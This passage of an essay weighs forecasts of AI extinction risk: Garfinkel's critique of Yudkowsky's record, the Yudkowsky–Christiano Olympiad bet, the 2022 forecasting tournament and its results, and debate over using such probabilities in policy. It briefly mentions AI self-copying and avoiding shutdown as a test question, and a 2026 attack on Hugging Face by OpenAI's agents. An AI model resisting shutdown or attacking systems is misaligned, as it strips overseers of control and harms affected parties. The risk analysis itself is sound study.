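Sceptics' views need dividing in the same way. Pinker, a psychologist, has expertise on whether intelligence in people goes with a desire for dominance, though AI systems trained to win high scores may turn out differently. He has less authority on how capable AI will become, and IT之家 reports that he admits he underestimated language models. He also admits that he didn't foresee how recklessly companies would release their products. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, clear accountability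 and human control. A reader who trusted Pinker completely would stop worrying about most extinction scenarios but still have good reason to support stricter oversight of AI companies.

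## What forecasting records show about the pessimists

Goldman thought track records may be a novice's best evidence for choosing between experts. Nobody has a record of predicting what superintelligences do. But Yudkowsky has been making forecasts about dangerous technology since the 1990s, and in 2022 well over a hundred other people gave probabilities for events whose outcomes are now known.

### Yudkowsky's early predictions

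Yudkowsky's April 2022 post provoked a strong reaction, although it contained hardly any new arguments. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, took this as a sign of how much people defer to Yudkowsky. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argues that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk any more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent. But he worries that people who overestimate this risk will neglect other dangers, become anxious and look like a cult.

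Garfinkel's oldest example concerns nanotechnology, which would let people build things atom by atom. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, wrongly guessed that it would arrive by 2010. He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it and that extinction was the default result, so he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. Garfinkel understands this to be a large part of why Yudkowsky founded the institute that became MIRI. In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", but the team did not.

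Another example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would take off. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to write an AI that needed little computing power. The AI would then rewrite its own code and soon become overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and developers have since relied on enormous amounts of both. Garfinkel also says Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. But in a passage Garfinkel quotes in a footnote, Yudkowsky said this "doesn't sound right" except for the last stage of a process that might take years. Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.

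Garfinkel's remaining examples are less useful to an outsider. He thinks Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had important gaps, yet Yudkowsky already put the chance of doom at around 50%. To decide whether Yudkowsky was overconfident, an outsider would have to judge the arguments, which they hoped to avoid by looking at a track record.

Garfinkel calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also gave himself about a 50% chance of eventually wanting to correct something in the post. Almost anyone who made 100 predictions would look foolish if a critic picked the worst three. Readers can use such a list to refute the claim that Yudkowsky is nearly always right, but not to estimate how often he is wrong.

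### What his defenders replied

One commenter compared citing the nanotechnology example to digging up somebody's school essays. Yudkowsky asks readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and he said when he made his 2001 forecast that it was "only a guess". Garfinkel answered that very few 20-year-olds start an organisation because they expect a new technology to kill everyone within about a decade. He thinks the example matters because it closely resembles what Yudkowsky now says about AI. Another commenter added that people can't remove a failed prediction from their record by disowning it. Someone replied that people who visibly learn from a mistake give others more reason to think they won't repeat it.

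The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident, but called Garfinkel's conclusion "transparently false". He considers Yudkowsky one of the few best thinkers on a very difficult subject, and argues that people who break new ground will inevitably have mixed records, while researchers who make no bold claims have no embarrassing failures. Ngo also pointed out that such comparisons favour people who publish their all-things-considered views over those who publish independent impressions. He would defer to Yudkowsky about which ideas to take seriously, but discount his probabilities.

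Garfinkel replied that someone can be unusually innovative without giving unusually accurate probabilities. Being early can even be a sign of overconfidence, because someone who needs less evidence for a conclusion can reach it before everyone else.

Ngo then argued that the exact probabilities seldom matter much. Suppose a project is worthwhile only if Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims, to which he gives 90% and everyone else 10%. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence, then give it 30% of the weight:

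0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%.

The project is then about twice as valuable as it would be at 10%, and Ngo thinks a factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties in funding alignment work.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave an example where the factor is far larger. Preventing extinction by a pandemic achieves little if AI kills everyone anyway. A 50% chance of AI doom therefore halves the value of pandemic work. A 99.99% chance, which is Shah's guess at Yudkowsky's view, divides it by 10,000. Halving that 99.99% chance would make pandemic work about 5,000 times as valuable. Ngo objected that anyone who borrows Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger should also borrow his view that extra money for AI safety achieves very little. That objection is fair for a donor choosing between the two causes, but the probability still matters.

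Garfinkel later listed what he would change in a second version of the post. He conceded that he had supported his main claim poorly, because he had not weighed Yudkowsky's failures against Yudkowsky's long study of AI risk and role in developing the arguments. He would either defend the claim properly or present the post as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He would also explain that he had noticed the pattern while reading old documents and then used the examples that came to mind. He would clarify that he was criticising Yudkowsky for being too confident about sudden take-off given the arguments of the time. He might also drop an example about arguments from decision theory. He still thought the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

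### A forecast that Yudkowsky won

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that, for at least one of the 2022 to 2025 contests, an AI built before the contest could win gold. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, and when Yudkowsky didn't raise that figure, Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

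In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the company tested the model in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and that it wrote its proofs in ordinary language. There was some doubt about the terms of the forecasts. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that Yudkowsky had spoken of AI having the ability by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano's own 8% forecast was for systems that existed before the contest. The market resolved to "yes", and a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

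Christiano scores the forecasts by dividing the probability Yudkowsky gave to what happened, 16%, by his own, 8%. The ratio is 2, which earns Yudkowsky one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, and Christiano would have earned an eighth of a bit. A person who had trusted them equally could now give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight and Christiano one third.

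A commenter thought this change was far too large and suggested multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had spent long on the question, and Christiano had never worked on automated theorem proving. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

How far to update toward Yudkowsky depends on the subject. Doubling his weight is defensible for another forecast about AI and mathematics. For catastrophe, the relevant ratio is the probability of a gold medal if the pessimists are right about superintelligence, divided by its probability if they are wrong. Someone might put these at 21% and 20%, a ratio of 1.05, since an AI can be good at mathematics whether or not people can align it.

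In the illustrative case, someone with 10% credence in the pessimists' account puts the overall risk at 11.3%. A result that multiplied the odds of that account being right by 1.05 would raise the risk to 11.7%, while one that doubled the odds would raise it to 18.9%. Reaching 90% credence would require multiplying the odds by 81, which would take seven independent results that each doubled them, or about 90 that each multiplied them by 1.05.

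Yudkowsky also thought a gold medal probably wouldn't happen. Another forecaster in the comments gave it 30% and so deserves almost one bit more credit than Yudkowsky. Christiano is a poor stand-in for optimists, since he now gives even odds of an AI takeover on the fastest route to advanced AI. He and Yudkowsky had looked for a question on which Yudkowsky's picture of AI implied a bold prediction, but they couldn't find a clear disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days".

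### The 2022 tournament

A larger body of evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. The rest were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear war and other dangers.

Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed theirs with other superforecasters, and specialists with other specialists. Next, the organisers merged the groups, and everyone argued again and submitted new forecasts. There was prize money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

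The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar report the median forecasts about AI. "Extinction" includes any fall in the human population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
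| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

In a later survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI specialists. The two groups are about 2.7 bits apart on the log-odds scale, but the specialists are more than 8 bits from a pessimist who says 95%. The comparison is rough, because the survey asked about AI that could replace human workers, which needn't be superintelligent. Still, the typical AI specialist in the tournament was much closer to the superforecasters than to Yudkowsky.

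*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views despite months of argument. Some participants blamed the format, in which they wrote comments to mostly anonymous usernames and could wait more than a week for an answer. One participant had forgotten his own reasoning by the time an answer came.

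Who took part also matters. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of specialists, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously. The specialists' median might have been lower if the organisers had drawn them from the whole field.

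Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, so the organisers also asked people to predict one another's answers. In both groups, those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. This would support the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting the distant future. But the superforecasters did better than the other group only at predicting fellow superforecasters, many of whom already knew one another's views.

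### Eight weeks of trying to agree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive method, asking 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to work out why they disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their views had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

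Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's case well. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with the sceptics giving a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

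The two groups reached these figures from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as when many large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

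One commenter suggested that the worried group relied on theory because they were predicting a break with history, whereas the sceptics could point out that nothing like it had ever happened. Another replied that this was probably the explanation but didn't justify the pessimists' view, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their good forecasting records. The sceptics' continued doubt counts against the claim that the case for doom is obvious to any careful reader, but they earned their records on questions where assuming slow change is usually a good policy.

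Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One leading crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a demonstration of this general kind, but it doesn't settle whether an AI can keep copying itself while people try to shut it down.

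### How accurate the forecasters were

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the Olympiad.

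| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave each result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But the results largely share one cause, which is that language models improved faster than most people expected. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the specialists by a factor of only two to four, and only as forecasters of AI progress. Yudkowsky's 16% for Olympiad gold was about twice the specialists' figure and seven times the superforecasters', even though he gave it almost a year before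 the tournament closed.

By 2026, AI progress had also surprised Pinker and alarmed Christiano, who had long expected AI to take off gradually. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's old view that progress could be abrupt, although he had imagined it happening in a basement rather than in developers' huge data centres.

Forecasters overestimate progress in some technologies. The same participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50, and they expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. So it would be a mistake to conclude that experts always underestimate technological progress and that the most dramatic forecast is therefore the safest.

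The Institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on the early questions and how worried they were about AI or any other long-term danger. It had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noticed that three of the strongest performers in Alexander's forecasting contests gave higher AI risks than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny and that they might have noticed the pattern because they agreed with the higher estimates.

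### Predicting AI progress and predicting catastrophe

The collaboration's figures suggest why there was no correlation. If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, its probability is

P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI).

Using the groups' medians, the second factor is about 20/88 = 23% for the worried group and 0.12/90 = 0.13% for the sceptics. If the sceptics became certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Almost all of the disagreement is about the second factor, and test scores provide little evidence about it.

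Faster progress could affect the second factor indirectly, because it leaves people less time to solve alignment or agree on a treaty. Someone who underestimated the speed of AI should therefore raise their estimate of the risk somewhat. How much depends on how useful the lost time would have been, which accurate forecasts of MATH scores don't show.

Forecasters also improve through feedback, and they get none about human extinction. *Is it so much to ask* cites a review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. Even if humanity survives to 2100, that will be only weak evidence about who was right. Someone who gave extinction a 3% chance will have given survival 97%, and someone who said 0.38% will have given it 99.62%. The ratio of those probabilities is 1.03, which is weaker evidence than the commenter thought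 the Olympiad should be.

Very confident pessimists are easier to test. If humanity survived, the superforecasters would have given that outcome about 20 times the probability given by someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 95%. The date in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast has passed, and humanity survived. But his present claim about AI is conditional, so it fails only if somebody builds a superintelligence with something like current methods and people survive. Neither his earlier failed forecasts nor his successful one about the Olympiad directly tests this claim.

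### Whether governments should use these numbers

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government needs some public justification for a probability before using it to restrict people's freedom. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can use a well-tested theory to calculate an asteroid's path. Neither method is available for extinction by AI, which leaves only the judgement of forecasters.

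Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good record makes that judgement reliable, because records are very weak evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to something that doesn't happen loses 0.0001 points out of a possible 1. They could give a 1% chance to many events whose real chance was one in a million and still have an excellent score.

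The tournament's organisers found support for this worry in a separate survey of the public. When they asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An Institute employee thought that specialists and superforecasters would be less sensitive to the wording, but nobody had tested how much less.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Some analysts are more willing to use forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which studies whether faster science is worth its dangers, treats the tournament as the best available source on future biological catastrophes, while acknowledging that superforecasters and specialists disagreed widely.

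The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid acting on some view of the risk, even if it never states a number. Suppose a safety rule would cost the United States $10 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, so the rule is worth its cost if the risk is above about 0.003%. Officials who accept the other figures but reject the rule are acting as if the risk were lower than that.

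Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that "a tenth" is as much a guess as the risk itself, and that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should carry the burden of proof. The first answer is a good reason to distrust the exact threshold, but it doesn't favour inaction, because officials who reject the rule are also guessing about its effect. The second is a political principle, and people can accept it without believing that the risk is small. Anyone who does accept it should admit that they would let AI development continue even if the danger were real but impossible to prove in advance.

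Forecasters can also agree about what to do even when their estimates are unreliable. The superforecasters' and specialists' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed nearly eightfold, yet when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share. Estimates matter more for a halt, which would be hard to justify if the risk were negligible. A government that adopts only policies that would be worthwhile even with negligible risk will therefore reject a halt. That treats the probability of catastrophe as about zero, and even the superforecasters' median for 2100 was higher.
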